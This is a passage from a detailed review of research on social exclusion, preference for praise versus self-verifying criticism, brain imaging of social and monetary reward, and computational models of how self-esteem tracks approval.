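If this is right, the circumstances of an exclusion should make little difference to the first reaction and more difference later. Hartgerink and colleagues, who included Williams himself, tested this using 52 experiments that varied a second factor besides exclusion, such as who the other players were. The second factor changed the effect of exclusion by 0.46 standard deviations on the first measure and by only 0.19 on the last, the opposite of what Williams predicted. On measures of the four needs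 alone, the figures were 0.39 and 0.77, as he predicted. But the pattern reversed again, to 0.37 and 0.13, when they kept only the need measures on which participants first reported how they felt during the game and later how they felt afterwards. Some of these subsets are very small. Hartgerink and colleagues concluded that the model should allow circumstances to affect even the first reaction.

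They also calculated that an experiment would need 2,186 people to detect differences of this size reliably at both points. The experiments in their analysis averaged 110. Experiments that small can easily miss such differences, which may be why the studies of computers and the Klan found no significant difference between kinds of excluder. There is strong evidence that exclusion hurts even when people know it means little, but only weak evidence that knowing this makes no difference to how much it hurts.

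### Other explanations for the distress

Most people expect a fair share of the ball, so exclusion might distress them because it is surprising. To test this, Jauch and colleagues warned some participants that they would very probably be excluded. In the first study, with 93 people, the warning reduced distress by about half a standard deviation. Three further studies found no such benefit. Across all four, people who were warned averaged 6.39 on a nine-point scale of threatened needs, compared with 6.47 for those who were not. Many people didn't fully believe the warning. In one study the experimenters put the chance of exclusion at 95%, but participants put it at 67% on average. However, participants who thought exclusion was more likely felt no better when it happened. People also enjoy getting far more than a fair share, which is surprising too, so surprise alone can't explain why exclusion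 feels bad.

These results fit poorly with the idea that self-esteem behaves like a prediction error, which implies that an expected rejection should hurt less. A verbal warning may not change the expectations people learn from experience. But Jauch and colleagues also cite research in which exclusion hurt just as much after it had happened repeatedly.

Excluded players may also be bored, or frustrated that they can't influence the game. Telling them that the other players are programs, or paying them, removes neither problem. Law and Williams ran a more useful experiment, using a game like Cyberball but without its human features or the instruction to visualise the scene. Exclusion from this game caused no distress, except in people who started to think of the other players as having a will of their own. Since excluded players had just as little to do and as little control in this version,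 boredom and frustration can't fully explain the distress in Cyberball. However, Williams reports this result in only one sentence of his review and gives no numbers.

In the fourth study by Jauch and colleagues, computer-generated team leaders picked everyone except the participant. The task involved no ball game, and participants only watched a short selection. They still felt worse afterwards, though less so than after Cyberball. The study had no comparison group of participants who were picked, so we can't tell how much of the change came from exclusion.

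Loss of control could still account for part of the usual score. In *Rapid heartbeat, but dry palms*, a study of about 50 people, exclusion lowered control the most and did not significantly lower self-esteem. *Measuring Ostracism-Induced Changes in Consumption of Palatable Food* found that exclusion threatened belonging and self-esteem but not control. Averaging the four needs hides this disagreement, which matters because sociometer theory's prediction is specifically about self-esteem.

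The questionnaire may exaggerate the distress. Someone who received two throws out of 30 can truthfully report feeling invisible without having minded much. Baumeister's argument about remembered feelings also applies, because the questions are about how people felt earlier. But some evidence doesn't depend on such questions. People are usually slower to recognise negative words, except when the words fit their current situation. Erel and colleagues used this in a reaction-time test, which also indicated that the robots had made people feel excluded. In another study, participants' blood pressure rose during Cyberball, though they didn't show the full bodily response to a threat. And Jauch and colleagues' warning gave some participants a strong hint about the study's purpose, yet those participants reported no more distress than the others.

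Most Cyberball experiments have no neutral condition, which was also the problem behind the dispute over the 2009 meta-analyses. Jauch and colleagues largely solved it for Cyberball by measuring people's feelings both before and after the game. Scores didn't change after inclusion and got much worse after exclusion. This supports the view that exclusion itself does harm, but the scores combined all four needs, so they don't show how far self-esteem fell.

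### What sets off the reaction

People can feel rejected without believing that any person disapproves of them, so the signal must depend on something besides their considered judgement of what others think. The game without human features suggests that this other input is the appearance of agents who pay attention to each other and not to oneself. Cyberball keeps this appearance even when players know that a program controls the other players. The robots also gave this appearance, because they turned towards each other as they "threw" the ball.

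This may also explain why exclusion by random draw did not lower self-esteem in 1995. Those students learned that chance had assigned them to work alone, but they never watched anyone ignore them. The questionnaires also differed, so the comparison is uncertain. A good test would be a normal game of Cyberball in which a visible lottery decided who got each throw. If people still felt rejected, the sight of others playing without them would be enough to cause the reaction. The brain might have innate detectors for such social cues, or people might have learned to react this way over years in which being ignored usually meant that someone preferred other company.

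## Why some people choose unfavourable feedback

When experimenters let people choose whose opinion of them to hear, many of those with a low view of themselves choose someone who views them unfavourably. This is puzzling if approval is a reward, especially since people like acceptance so reliably that they mind being left out even by a computer program.

Self-enhancement theory holds that people want to see themselves more favourably, which implies that everyone prefers praise. Gordon Allport described such a need in 1937, and some later psychologists argued that it is stronger than any competing motive. Self-verification theory, which William Swann proposed in 1983, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. In Swann's view, people use their self-views to predict how others will treat them and decide how to act. An opinion that contradicts a firmly held self-view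 is therefore unsettling, even if it is flattering.

Self-enhancement theory and self-verification theory both predict that people who think well of themselves will prefer praise. They differ only on people who think badly of themselves, who self-enhancement theory predicts will prefer praise and self-verification theory predicts will prefer criticism. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. A study that finds a general preference for praise without measuring self-views therefore can't show which theory is right.

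### Choosing the critic

In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) compared 28 people with major depression, 25 people who had low self-esteem but were not depressed, and 20 people with high self-esteem. Each participant believed that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of them from their questionnaires. The experimenter said there was only time to read one full profile, so participants chose one after reading a short summary of each. One summary described a happy, confident person, and the other an unhappy person who was uncomfortable around others. Among the depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavourable profile, compared with 64% of the low self-esteem group and 25% of the high self-esteem group.

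People mostly chose the profile they thought was more accurate. On an 11-point scale, depressed participants rated the unfavourable summary 7.9 for accuracy and the favourable one 5.7. The low self-esteem group rated the two about equally on average, but of the 22 members who thought one was more accurate, 19 chose that one.

People can choose to read a profile without enjoying it, though. When participants also rated how much they wanted to read each profile, depressed participants gave the unfavourable one 9.9 out of 11 but still gave the favourable one 7.9. People with high self-esteem gave the unfavourable profile 8.4, so they were curious about criticism too. Depressed participants may simply have wanted to hear more from the student who seemed to understand them.

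The depressed participants also remained interested in praise. When Giesler and colleagues asked participants which of five traits they most wanted feedback on, all three groups tended to favour the traits they thought were their best. This tendency was weaker in depressed people, 36% of whom put their best trait first, compared with 58% of people with high self-esteem.

One of Swann's experiments from 1992 measured feelings and choices separately. People with negative self-views were sad after criticism and pleased after praise, but when they could ask for more feedback, they still asked for criticism. In another study from that year, depressed students preferred meeting someone who had criticised them to doing an unrelated task, so they weren't choosing the critic only to avoid an admirer.

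Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, describe a third experiment from 1992, in which people thought aloud while choosing between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. One participant with a negative self-view liked the favourable evaluation but doubted it, and remarked that the critic "seems to know more about me". People with negative self-views tended to choose the critic, but the effect was small. For the 81 participants, Kwang and Swann give correlations of 0.14 for a general preference for praise and 0.13 for a preference for feedback that matches one's self-view.

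Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, calls the evidence for self-verification weak and circumstantial. Hart, Cease and colleagues (2023) found support for self-verification in two preregistered studies, reported in *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, and concluded that more depressed people reconstruct their past to seem more depressed. But a low mood also brings bad memories to mind more easily, which could produce a similar pattern in people with no wish to confirm their view of themselves.

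### Praise first, comparison later

A person can recognise praise just by noticing that an opinion is favourable, but to judge whether the opinion matches their view of themselves, they also have to recall that view and compare the two. In 1990 Swann and three colleagues reasoned that people who couldn't finish the comparison would choose praise.

When participants had to choose quickly between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator, they chose the favourable one whatever they thought of themselves. People with negative self-views chose the unfavourable one only when they had time to think. Rehearsing a phone number while choosing had the same effect as hurrying.

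These results support the proposed order, but they show what people chose, not how they felt. A distracted person may pick the favourable evaluator because "choose the nicer one" is the easiest rule to follow, rather than because praise feels rewarding.

Ashokkumar and Swann think the early preference for praise is inborn. They cite studies in which infants of about five months preferred approving tones of voice to disapproving ones and looked longer at smiling faces. This is some evidence for their view, but babies could have learned the preference by that age. A preference for feedback that matches the self-view does not appear until mid-childhood, as one would expect if children first need a self-view to compare the feedback with.

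### Spouses and dates

Outside the laboratory, people have plenty of time to compare a partner's opinion of them with their own. In a 1994 study, Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon asked couples to rate themselves and each other on qualities such as intelligence, and to describe their relationship. A simple liking for praise can't explain the results for married people. Those with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them. Those with positive self-views felt less intimate with spouses who thought either badly or extremely highly of them.

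Unlike married people, people who were dating preferred partners who thought well of them, even if their own self-view was negative. Kwang and Swann reported a correlation between a partner's favourable appraisal and intimacy of 0.19 among 179 people who were dating and zero among 165 who were married. The effect of a match between appraisal and self-view was zero in dating and 0.30 in marriage.

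Swann's explanation is that dating is a kind of trial, in which criticism may mean the relationship is about to end, while married people can more safely hear that their spouse has noticed their faults. But the study didn't assign people to marry or date, and the two groups differ in age and much else. An unhappy marriage could also change how spouses rate themselves and each other.

### What the combined studies show

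For years, prominent reviewers treated a 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides as decisive evidence that self-enhancement is the stronger motive. Kwang and Swann point out that five of its six studies did not measure participants' existing self-views, a limitation Sedikides had acknowledged. The remaining study, with 120 people, found nearly equal correlations for enhancement (0.50) and verification (0.46).

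Kwang and Swann therefore combined the studies that had measured self-views and grouped them by the kind of response. In the table below, "praise" is the correlation between favourable feedback and a better response across all participants. "Match" is how much stronger this preference for praise was in people with positive self-views than in people with negative ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, subtracting "match" from "praise" roughly shows what people with negative self-views preferred. A positive result means they preferred praise, and a negative one means they preferred criticism.

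| Response | Studies | Praise | Match | People with negative self-views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings after feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 | +0.16 |
| Judgements of feedback, such as its accuracy | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | +0.23 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.14 |

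People with negative self-views still feel better after praise than after criticism, though the difference is smaller than it is for other people. When choosing between the two, they have almost no preference on average. The depressed people in the 1996 study, most of whom chose criticism, were therefore an extreme case.

Kwang and Swann conclude that feelings mainly follow self-enhancement, while judgements and choices mainly follow self-verification. Their significance tests overstate how certain this is. The tests treat every participant as a separate comparison between the two motives, although each study gives only one. If we count studies instead, the difference is about half its standard error for choices and about one and a half times for judgements, so either could easily be due to chance. The difference for feelings is about three times its standard error and remains significant,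 as do both differences for relationships, at roughly 2.7 and 4 times.

The results also depend on how researchers ask about choice. When people rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback, praise had a larger effect (0.41) than feedback that matched their view of themselves (0.27). When they had to pick one kind, matching feedback had the larger effect (0.32, against 0.18 for praise).

The division by risk of rejection needs some caution because Kwang and Swann adopted it after seeing the results on choice. They counted dating as high-risk, along with marriages in which the spouse had rated the person's overall worth or qualities such as warmth. They counted marriages as low-risk if the spouse had rated specific traits such as intelligence. Two studies by Neff and Karney, of 82 and 169 people, help test this division because the same couples rated both overall worth and specific traits.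 Agreement about specific traits had a small association with staying married (0.14 and 0.17), while agreement about overall worth had almost none (0.03 and −0.06). Someone who thinks they are bad at maths may be glad to have a spouse who knows it, but may not want a spouse who agrees that they are worthless.

In a 1999 experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, 50 participants chose between a favourable evaluator and a critical one who they knew was likely to reject them. People with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator even more strongly than other people did.

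### Is praise still a reward for someone who refuses it?

In the simplest version of an approval reward, a more favourable opinion always produces more reward, whatever people think of themselves. The results on feelings mostly fit this. The results on choice are also consistent with it, because people choose by value, which includes what they expect to happen later and any other rewards available. But the choice results mean that we can't predict whose company someone will seek just from who approves of them most.

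If praise is always rewarding, disbelieving it can't by itself explain why some people choose a critic. Suppose the reward from an opinion is its favourability multiplied by how far the person believes it. Praise that scores +3 with a belief of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.3, while criticism that scores −2 with a belief of 0.8 gives −1.6. The praise is barely rewarding but still better than the criticism, so the person would need some other reason to choose the critic, such as wanting to know which faults to correct.

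Another possibility is that people value accuracy or predictability for its own sake. This adds a penalty for any gap between the feedback and the self-view:

reward = *a* × favourability − *b* × (gap between feedback and self-view)

Here *a* is the weight a person gives to praise and *b* is the weight they give to feedback that matches their self-view. Someone with a self-view of −2 would get 3*a* − 5*b* from praise of +3, which is 5 points from their self-view, and −2*a* from criticism of −2, which matches it. They should prefer the criticism whenever *b* is larger than *a*. The same formula explains why people with positive self-views might dislike extreme praise from a spouse.

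People might also take unearned praise as a warning of later rejection. An admirer who overrates someone may leave on discovering the truth, and Kwang and Swann suggest that an overly favourable spouse seems to expect more than the person can deliver. On this account, people enjoy the praise but expect rejection to follow. This explanation works well for marriage, where people have a lot to lose. It is less convincing for the 1996 experiment, in which participants were only choosing what to read and had no relationship with either student. They could still have been acting on a habit learned with people who mattered more to them.

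Bodily responses to praise complicate the claim that people with negative self-views enjoy it. In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on what people say they feel. In their experiment, as Ashokkumar and Swann describe it, people with negative self-views responded to praise with changes in blood pressure, expression and posture that suggested threat. Criticism produced changes associated with approaching something. This counts against the idea that they merely disbelieve praise, since a compliment they dismiss should have little effect on them. It doesn't show whether they dislike praise that conflicts with their self-view or fear being found out, because either could make them tense.

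In research by Kille and colleagues, people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment from a romantic partner as much as anyone when they thought about it concretely, as a remark about something they had done. They enjoyed it less when they thought about what it meant. So these people can find praise rewarding, at least until they compare it with their view of themselves. This is consistent with all three explanations, because a person has to make that comparison before they can doubt the praise, feel misunderstood or worry about disappointing someone.

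### How to tell the explanations apart

A better test would use praise that people cannot doubt, such as a high score on a test they watch a machine mark, and would keep the result private. If disbelief or fear of later rejection spoils praise, people with low self-esteem should enjoy the score as much as anyone. If they value predictability, the score should still unsettle them, at least until their self-view changes to match it. Wood and colleagues came close to this test in 2005, finding that people with low self-esteem were anxious after a success, apparently because it surprised them. But a success can also raise other people's expectations, which is why the result should be private. Researchers could test fear of rejection separately by varying whether participants will meet the person who praised them again.

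Computational models could estimate how much each influence contributes. In *Self-utility distance as a computational approach to understanding self-concept clarity*, García-Arch, Korn and Fuentemilla (2025) measured the gap between how people see themselves and how useful they think their traits are. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 100 on 50 traits, then rated how useful each trait was in their current life. Someone who rates their independence at 80 but its usefulness at 30 has a gap of 50 on that trait. A person's self-utility distance is their average gap across all the traits.

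People with larger self-utility distances had lower self-esteem, with correlations of about −0.46 among 155 students and −0.48 in an online sample of 323. They also had a less clear sense of who they were. The online participants also rated their ideal selves. The gap between actual and ideal self predicted self-esteem about as well on its own (−0.47), and García-Arch and colleagues kept this gap, rather than self-utility distance, in their best model of self-esteem. Self-utility distance was the better predictor of how clear people's self-concept was.

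In a third study, 85 students estimated how useful each trait was and then saw the average estimate of 232 other people. García-Arch and colleagues compared five models of how the students learned from this feedback. In the winning model, which best described about 90% of them, a student corrects their estimates by a fraction of each prediction error and carries part of the correction over to similar traits. The model then pulls the result towards the student's self-view:

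estimate = γ × self-rating + (1 − γ) × learned estimate

The weight γ averaged 0.25, so a student who rates their own sociability at 20 but has learned from others that its usefulness is 80 would answer 65. Versions of the model with different learning rates for feedback that widened or narrowed the gap did worse. Whether people learn unequally from good and bad news about themselves is a separate question.

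García-Arch and colleagues think people do this to protect a stable view of themselves. The students may instead have used themselves as a rough guide to what is useful in general, which requires no such motive. Either way, their self-views affected their answers even though nobody was praising or criticising them. So some of what looks like a preference for feedback that matches people's self-views may come from how they form beliefs, before any reward is involved.

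Researchers could apply the same method to choices between evaluators. They would ask participants how much they believed each opinion and how likely they thought each evaluator was to reject them later. The model would include both answers, along with the opinion's favourability and its distance from the person's actual and ideal self. If distance from the actual self still predicted choices after accounting for belief and expected rejection, that would be good evidence that people value being seen accurately for its own sake.

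## Praise and money in the same brain scanner

To find out whether the brain treats approval as a reward, researchers have scanned people while they received praise and while they won money. In the best-known experiment, Izuma, Saito and Sadato scanned 19 young adults in Japan on two days (*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, 2008).

On the first day, participants repeatedly chose one of three cards and won 0, 30 or 60 yen. Their choices did not affect their overall winnings, which the experimenters had fixed at a high level, a low level or nothing for each block of eight rounds. Participants then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera. The experimenters told participants that other people would judge them from this material.

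On the second day, participants saw a photograph of themselves with a word or phrase that supposedly described the impression they had made. In fact everyone saw the same items. The experimenters grouped the items into blocks using desirability ratings from another 33 people, so that praise, like money, came at three levels.

People may enjoy reading pleasant words even when the words describe someone else. To control for this, the experimenters also showed participants impressions of other people, again at three levels. They could check whether the difference between strong and weak praise mattered more when the praise was about the participant.

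Money and praise both raised activity in the striatum, the larger structure that includes the ventral striatum. The overlap was clearest in two parts of the left striatum, the caudate nucleus and the putamen. In the left caudate, the signal rose steadily with the amount of money and with the strength of the praise. The researchers' institute, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences, said in a press release that the reward system "works similarly" for both (*Praise = money?*, 2008).

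### Why overlap does not show a shared code

Each small cube in an fMRI scan, called a voxel, gives a single reading for many thousands of neurons. If some of these neurons respond only to money and others only to praise, the voxel will respond to both, just as a building's shared electricity meter goes up whichever tenant switches something on.

Pattern classification partly avoids this problem by comparing many voxels at once. Suppose three neighbouring voxels respond to money with strengths of 3, 1 and 2, and to praise with strengths of 1, 3 and 2. The average is 2 in both cases, so an ordinary analysis finds a perfect overlap. But the patterns are opposites, because the voxel that responds most to money responds least to praise. If the same neurons handled both rewards, the patterns should look alike.

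Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, applied this method to the 2008 scans. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, to tell blocks with high winnings from blocks with none. They trained another to tell strong praise from no praise. Then they tested each classifier on the other kind of reward. These were the results in the left caudate, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

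| Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | 59.9% |
| Praise | Praise | 56.6% |
| Money | Praise | 59.9% |
| Praise | Money | 55.3% |

All four results were slightly but significantly better than chance. Each person contributed eight patterns to each test, or 152 for the whole group. Guessing would get 76 of them right, and the classifiers got between 84 and 91.

The classifier trained on money did just as well on praise as on money. This could mean that the two rewards share a neural code, as Wake and Izuma conclude, or that the classifier detected something else that both kinds of rewarding block had in common, such as closer attention.

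When compared directly, the patterns for high winnings and strong praise correlated at only 0.07 in the left caudate. They were not significantly similar in the left putamen, where the original study had also found a clear overlap. A wider search of the striatum found similar patterns in the nucleus accumbens on both sides, with correlations of about 0.1 at most. Wake and Izuma infer that only a small share of the neurons respond to both rewards. Even that doesn't strictly follow, because two separate sets of neurons would produce similar patterns if both were denser in the same voxels.

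One odd result is a reason for caution about correlations this small. The pattern for strong praise of oneself resembled the pattern for weak praise of someone else in all four regions tested, but resembled the pattern for money in only one. Wake and Izuma suggest that people may have enjoyed seeing others do badly. However, the pattern for weak praise of others was consistent from one scan to the next in only two of the four regions, so its resemblance to another pattern is hard to interpret in the other two.

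### An audience, two experts and Facebook

People may also expect approval before anyone has given it. In *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009) scanned 23 people as they decided whether to give 500 yen (about five US dollars) to each of 78 charities or keep the money. The participants made every decision twice, once while two observers seemed to be watching over a video link and once while the screen showed two empty chairs. The observers were recorded actors with neutral expressions, so participants never received actual approval. At the end, the researchers carried out one decision chosen at random.

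Participants donated 33.3 times on average when watched and 31.3 times when not. The difference came from charities they considered moderately important. When the researchers asked whether the observers had influenced them, 21 of 22 people said no. This fits Leary's finding that people who deny caring about others' opinions react to them anyway. However, the average difference was only two decisions in 78, so many of these participants were nearly right that the observers hadn't influenced them.

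In the six seconds before a choice, the left ventral striatum was more active when people were about to donate in public than when they were about to donate in private. When they were about to keep the money, its activity tended to be lower with an audience, though not significantly so. This pattern favours the idea that the region responded to expected approval, because a general response to being watched would have raised its activity before both choices.

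However, the analysis made this pattern easier to find. The researchers looked mainly at brain areas they had selected for being active before public donations and before private decisions to keep the money, the two cases where they predicted high activity. A patch of the ventral striatum outside those areas showed the same pattern, but only at a more lenient statistical threshold.

Other people's agreement can have a similar effect to praise. Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, asked 28 people to choose between a song they wanted and an unfamiliar one. Participants then saw which song each of two expert reviewers preferred, and received a token towards one of the songs, chosen at random. The ventral striatum was more active when both experts shared the participant's preference than when both preferred the other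 song. Receiving a token for the participant's preferred song activated the same region.

The experts' opinions had no effect on which token people got, so agreement didn't bring them the music. But the experts had judged songs rather than the participant. Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues note that people who share a taste in music tend to like each other, so agreement could be a sign of acceptance, though it could also be a sign of having picked a good song. Seven participants liked songs less the more the experts favoured them, yet as a group these seven showed the same response to agreement. Perhaps agreement pleased them anyway, or perhaps the region was responding to something other than reward.

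Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, again studied praise of the person. They interviewed 31 people on camera and told them that ten strangers would watch the video and choose words to describe them. About three weeks later, the participants lay in a scanner and saw positive words about themselves, positive words about another participant, and the results of a card game for money. Winning more money activated the ventral striatum. Stronger praise also activated it, and more so when the praise was for the participant than for the other person. The study repeated the main 2008 result in a larger group and improved on the method by having each participant rate how desirable the words were to them.

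The researchers had chosen both light and heavy Facebook users as participants. People used Facebook more intensely if their left nucleus accumbens responded more to praise of themselves than to praise of the other person, with a correlation of 0.40. The researchers had expected a link on both sides, but the correlation on the right was only 0.11. The response to money did not correlate significantly with Facebook use.

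The measure is the difference between a person's response to their own praise and their response to praise of someone else. A person can score highly either because their own praise excites them or because they respond little to strong praise of someone else. Meshi and colleagues found that the response to participants' own praise alone didn't predict Facebook use. The link with Facebook use may therefore have as much to do with how people compare themselves with others as with how much they like praise.

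Being included in a game may also activate the ventral striatum. *Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement* describes a ball-tossing experiment with 38 adults in which receiving more throws raised activity in the right ventral striatum. This fits reports from Cyberball players, who felt best when they got more than their share of the ball.

### Waiting for a smile and getting one

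The social incentive delay task lets researchers separate the expectation of a social reward from its arrival. Each round begins with a cue showing what a quick response could earn, such as a smiling face or a neutral one. After a short wait, a target appears, and the participant must press a button before it vanishes. The program usually adjusts how long the target stays on screen so that people succeed about two-thirds of the time. When they succeed, they see the face, or in some versions a thumbs-up or a friendly message. An older version uses money.

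*Mapping social reward and punishment processing in the human brain* (Martins, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies of the social task, with 502 participants. The striatum was more active while people waited for a social reward than while they waited for neutral feedback. Nine of the studies, with 272 people, also measured the response when the reward arrived. That response involved areas such as the medial frontal cortex and the amygdala, but the striatum was not among the main ones.

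This seems to conflict with the 2008 experiment, in which the striatum responded to the praise itself. One possible reason is that people in the delay task already expect a smile after seeing the cue, so the smile hardly surprises them. Schultz's monkeys showed the same shift, with dopamine cells firing at the light rather than at the juice. In the 2008 experiment, participants had no cue from which to predict the next word. The rewards were also very different, and people probably care more about a stranger's judgement of their character than about a photograph of a smile after a button press.

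The areas active before a social reward broadly matched those active before money in an earlier meta-analysis, although some were adjacent rather than identical. *Love is analogous to money in human brain*, which pooled data from 696 people expecting social rewards and 2,060 expecting money, also found a common circuit. But some of the similarity may come from preparing to act, because people in the delay task get ready to press a button for either reward, and Martins and colleagues also found increased activity in areas that control movement.

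Recent studies that used both versions of the task had different results for the ventral striatum. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a 2024 study of psychosis, found that the region was more active in successful rounds with a high reward than in successful rounds with none, whether the reward was social or money. In *Your smile won't affect me*, a 2023 study of about 120 people with and without psychiatric disorders, the region responded to the prospect of smiles but not of money, and the active area for smiles was only five voxels. In *Assessment of Reward-Related Brain Function After a Single Dose of Oxytocin*, a trial in autism, every cue activated the region, but its activity did not differ on average between social rewards and money, or between reward and no reward.

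Differences between people may explain part of this disagreement. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a 2025 study, the striatum responded more strongly to the prospect of social rewards than of money in people who said they particularly enjoyed friendly, reciprocal relationships. If this is right, a study's average result will depend on who takes part.

### One currency or separate circuits

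Someone deciding whether to donate in public has to weigh money against reputation. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain does this by converting all rewards to a single scale of value. The journal issue that carried the 2008 experiment also included a study linking the striatum to social status. In *For Love or Money*, a commentary on both studies, Saxe and Haushofer (2008) described the striatal activity as a common signal of reward for money, praise and status.

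*The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making* (Ruff and Fehr, 2014) describes two ways the brain might value social rewards. The same neural processes might value both social and non-social things, or evolution might have produced circuits dedicated to valuing interactions with other people. Because these dedicated circuits could lie in the same regions as the circuits for food or money and work in a similar way, overlap on a scan can't show which account is correct.

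Recordings from single neurons in animals are more direct. Wake and Izuma cite a monkey study in which only 6% of neurons in the striatum carried information about both juice and pictures of other monkeys. This is not strong evidence for separate social circuits, because studies comparing two non-social rewards also found little overlap. In rats, only 8% of neurons in the nucleus accumbens responded to both juice and a drug, and a monkey study found no such neurons. So neurons in the striatum seem to specialise in particular rewards, whether or not those rewards are social.

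The same specialisation is also a problem for the first version, at least in the striatum. But the brain only needs a common scale where it makes the comparison, which could be outside the striatum. The donation study left this possibility open because it did not investigate where the brain compares the two options. One candidate is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates*, people learned which options led to smiling or angry faces and which led to winning or losing money. Activity in this area followed the value of the options in both tasks.

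*Being right, but losing money* tested whether a social reward can make up for lost money. Participants gave advice that their partner sometimes ignored. Their striatum was more active after a gain than after a loss, and more active when their advice was right than when it was wrong. When the partner ignored them, being right and losing money produced about as much activity as being wrong and winning money. The two rewards seem to add together, as they would on a common scale. However, their signals would also add together if a voxel contained separate neurons for each reward.

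Researchers could run a stricter test by finding out how much money each person would give up to hear what a stranger liked about them, then checking whether that sum and the compliment produced equal signals. If the brain values money and praise on a common scale, the two signals should match even in people who would give up very different amounts.

Both versions could also be right, each about a different stage. *The impact of sociality and affective valence on brain activation* (2023), a meta-analysis of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, found that social experiences also involved areas associated with working out what other people think. To be pleased by the word "honest" under their photograph, people have to understand it as someone's opinion of them. Specialised areas might interpret the opinion and pass the result to a general system for valuing things.

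### Reward, surprise or importance

Most of these studies infer reward from activity in the striatum, a step known as reverse inference. But the striatum is also active when people face something unpleasant. Wilson, Colizzi and colleagues (2018), in *The Neural Substrate of Reward Anticipation in Health*, combined brain maps from 346 people and found that the striatum responded to the prospect of losing money as well as winning it. Martins and colleagues found the same for social punishments such as angry faces, though in only 129 people.

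The region may therefore respond to salience, meaning how important or attention-grabbing something is, whether good or bad. The 2023 meta-analysis gives this some support, because a classifier could usually tell pleasant from unpleasant experiences, but not when they were highly social. However, people facing a possible loss in the delay task also have a chance to avoid it, and they may find that rewarding. The donation study fits salience less well, because an audience should have been equally noticeable whether people were about to donate the money or keep it.

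Surprise could also explain the response to praise, since strangers' compliments are hard to predict and a very flattering one may exceed what people expected. In the learning study with smiling and angry faces, activity in the striatum followed prediction errors for both faces and money. Experiments that vary only the strength of praise can't separate its value from how far it exceeds expectations. To separate them, researchers need to know what each person expected before hearing each opinion. They also need to include criticism, because unexpected criticism should lower a signal of reward or prediction error but raise a signal of salience.

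Even if the signal reflects reward, these scans can't show whether praise is an innate or a learned reward, because the striatum responds to both. *Reward Network Activations of Win Versus Loss in a Monetary Gambling Task*, a 2025 paper, classifies appreciation, like money, as a secondary, or learned, reward, but the experiment did not test this classification. Even identical responses to praise and money would not show that praise is a learned reward, because the brain may process learned and innate rewards in the same way.

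## How self-esteem follows approval from one judgement to the next

If self-esteem depends on how approval compares with expectations, a compliment from someone who praises everybody should raise it less than the same compliment from a harsh critic. Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*. They recorded what people expected before each of a long series of judgements, and how people felt about themselves as the series went on.

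The 40 participants, mostly in their early twenties, each wrote a profile of themselves for what they believed was an online database. A week later, in a brain scanner, they were told whether each of 184 strangers liked or disliked them based on the profile. In fact, a computer had generated all the verdicts: 80 likes, 80 dislikes and 24 blanks.

The researchers told participants that the strangers fell into four groups, ranked by how approving they were of people in general, and gave each group a colour. The groups gave likes 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time. Participants knew the order of the groups but not the percentages. On each trial they saw a stranger's name and colour and had three seconds to predict whether that person liked them. Six seconds later a thumbs up or a thumbs down appeared. After every two or three trials, they moved a cursor between "very bad" and "very good" to show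 how good they felt about themselves at that moment. The researchers had explained that this was different from being in a good mood.

Participants predicted likes from 95% of the people in the most approving group, and from 87%, 30% and 13% of those in the other three. Their self-esteem rose after likes and fell after dislikes. It rose most after likes from the least approving group and fell most after dislikes from the most approving one. Changes in self-esteem correlated more strongly with the verdict itself (0.18) than with what the person had expected (−0.06, after allowing for the verdict).

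### The model

Will and colleagues describe the process with four equations. The first gives the social prediction error (SPE), which is the verdict minus the expected approval:

SPE(*t*) = feedback(*t*) − ESV(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of the trial. Feedback is 1 for a like, −1 for a dislike and 0 for a blank. ESV, the expected social value, is the approval that the participant expects from that stranger's group. Each verdict then corrects the expectation:

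ESV*ₖ*(*t* + 1) = ESV*ₖ*(*t*) + η × SPE(*t*)

The letter *k* stands for one of the four groups, and η is the learning rate. This is the standard learning rule, applied to each group separately. The third equation turns an expectation into the probability of predicting a like:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ESV + ESV₀) / *T*))

ESV₀ is a bias. People with a large positive bias go on predicting likes even from groups that mostly dislike them. *T*, the decision temperature, sets how random the predictions are, and e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. The last equation gives self-esteem:

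self-esteem(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × Σ γ^(*t* − *j*) × SPE(*j*) + ε

The symbol Σ sums the terms for every trial *j* from the first to the current one. The baseline *w*₀ is the level around which a person's self-esteem moves, and *w*₁ is how strongly prediction errors affect it. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older errors count for less. The last term, ε, is random noise.

On average γ was about 0.65, so an error kept 65% of its influence one trial later and 42% two trials later. Will and colleagues estimate that self-esteem depended on roughly the last six verdicts. The learning rate averaged only 0.04, so people hardly revised what they expected from a group, even though single verdicts changed how they felt about themselves.

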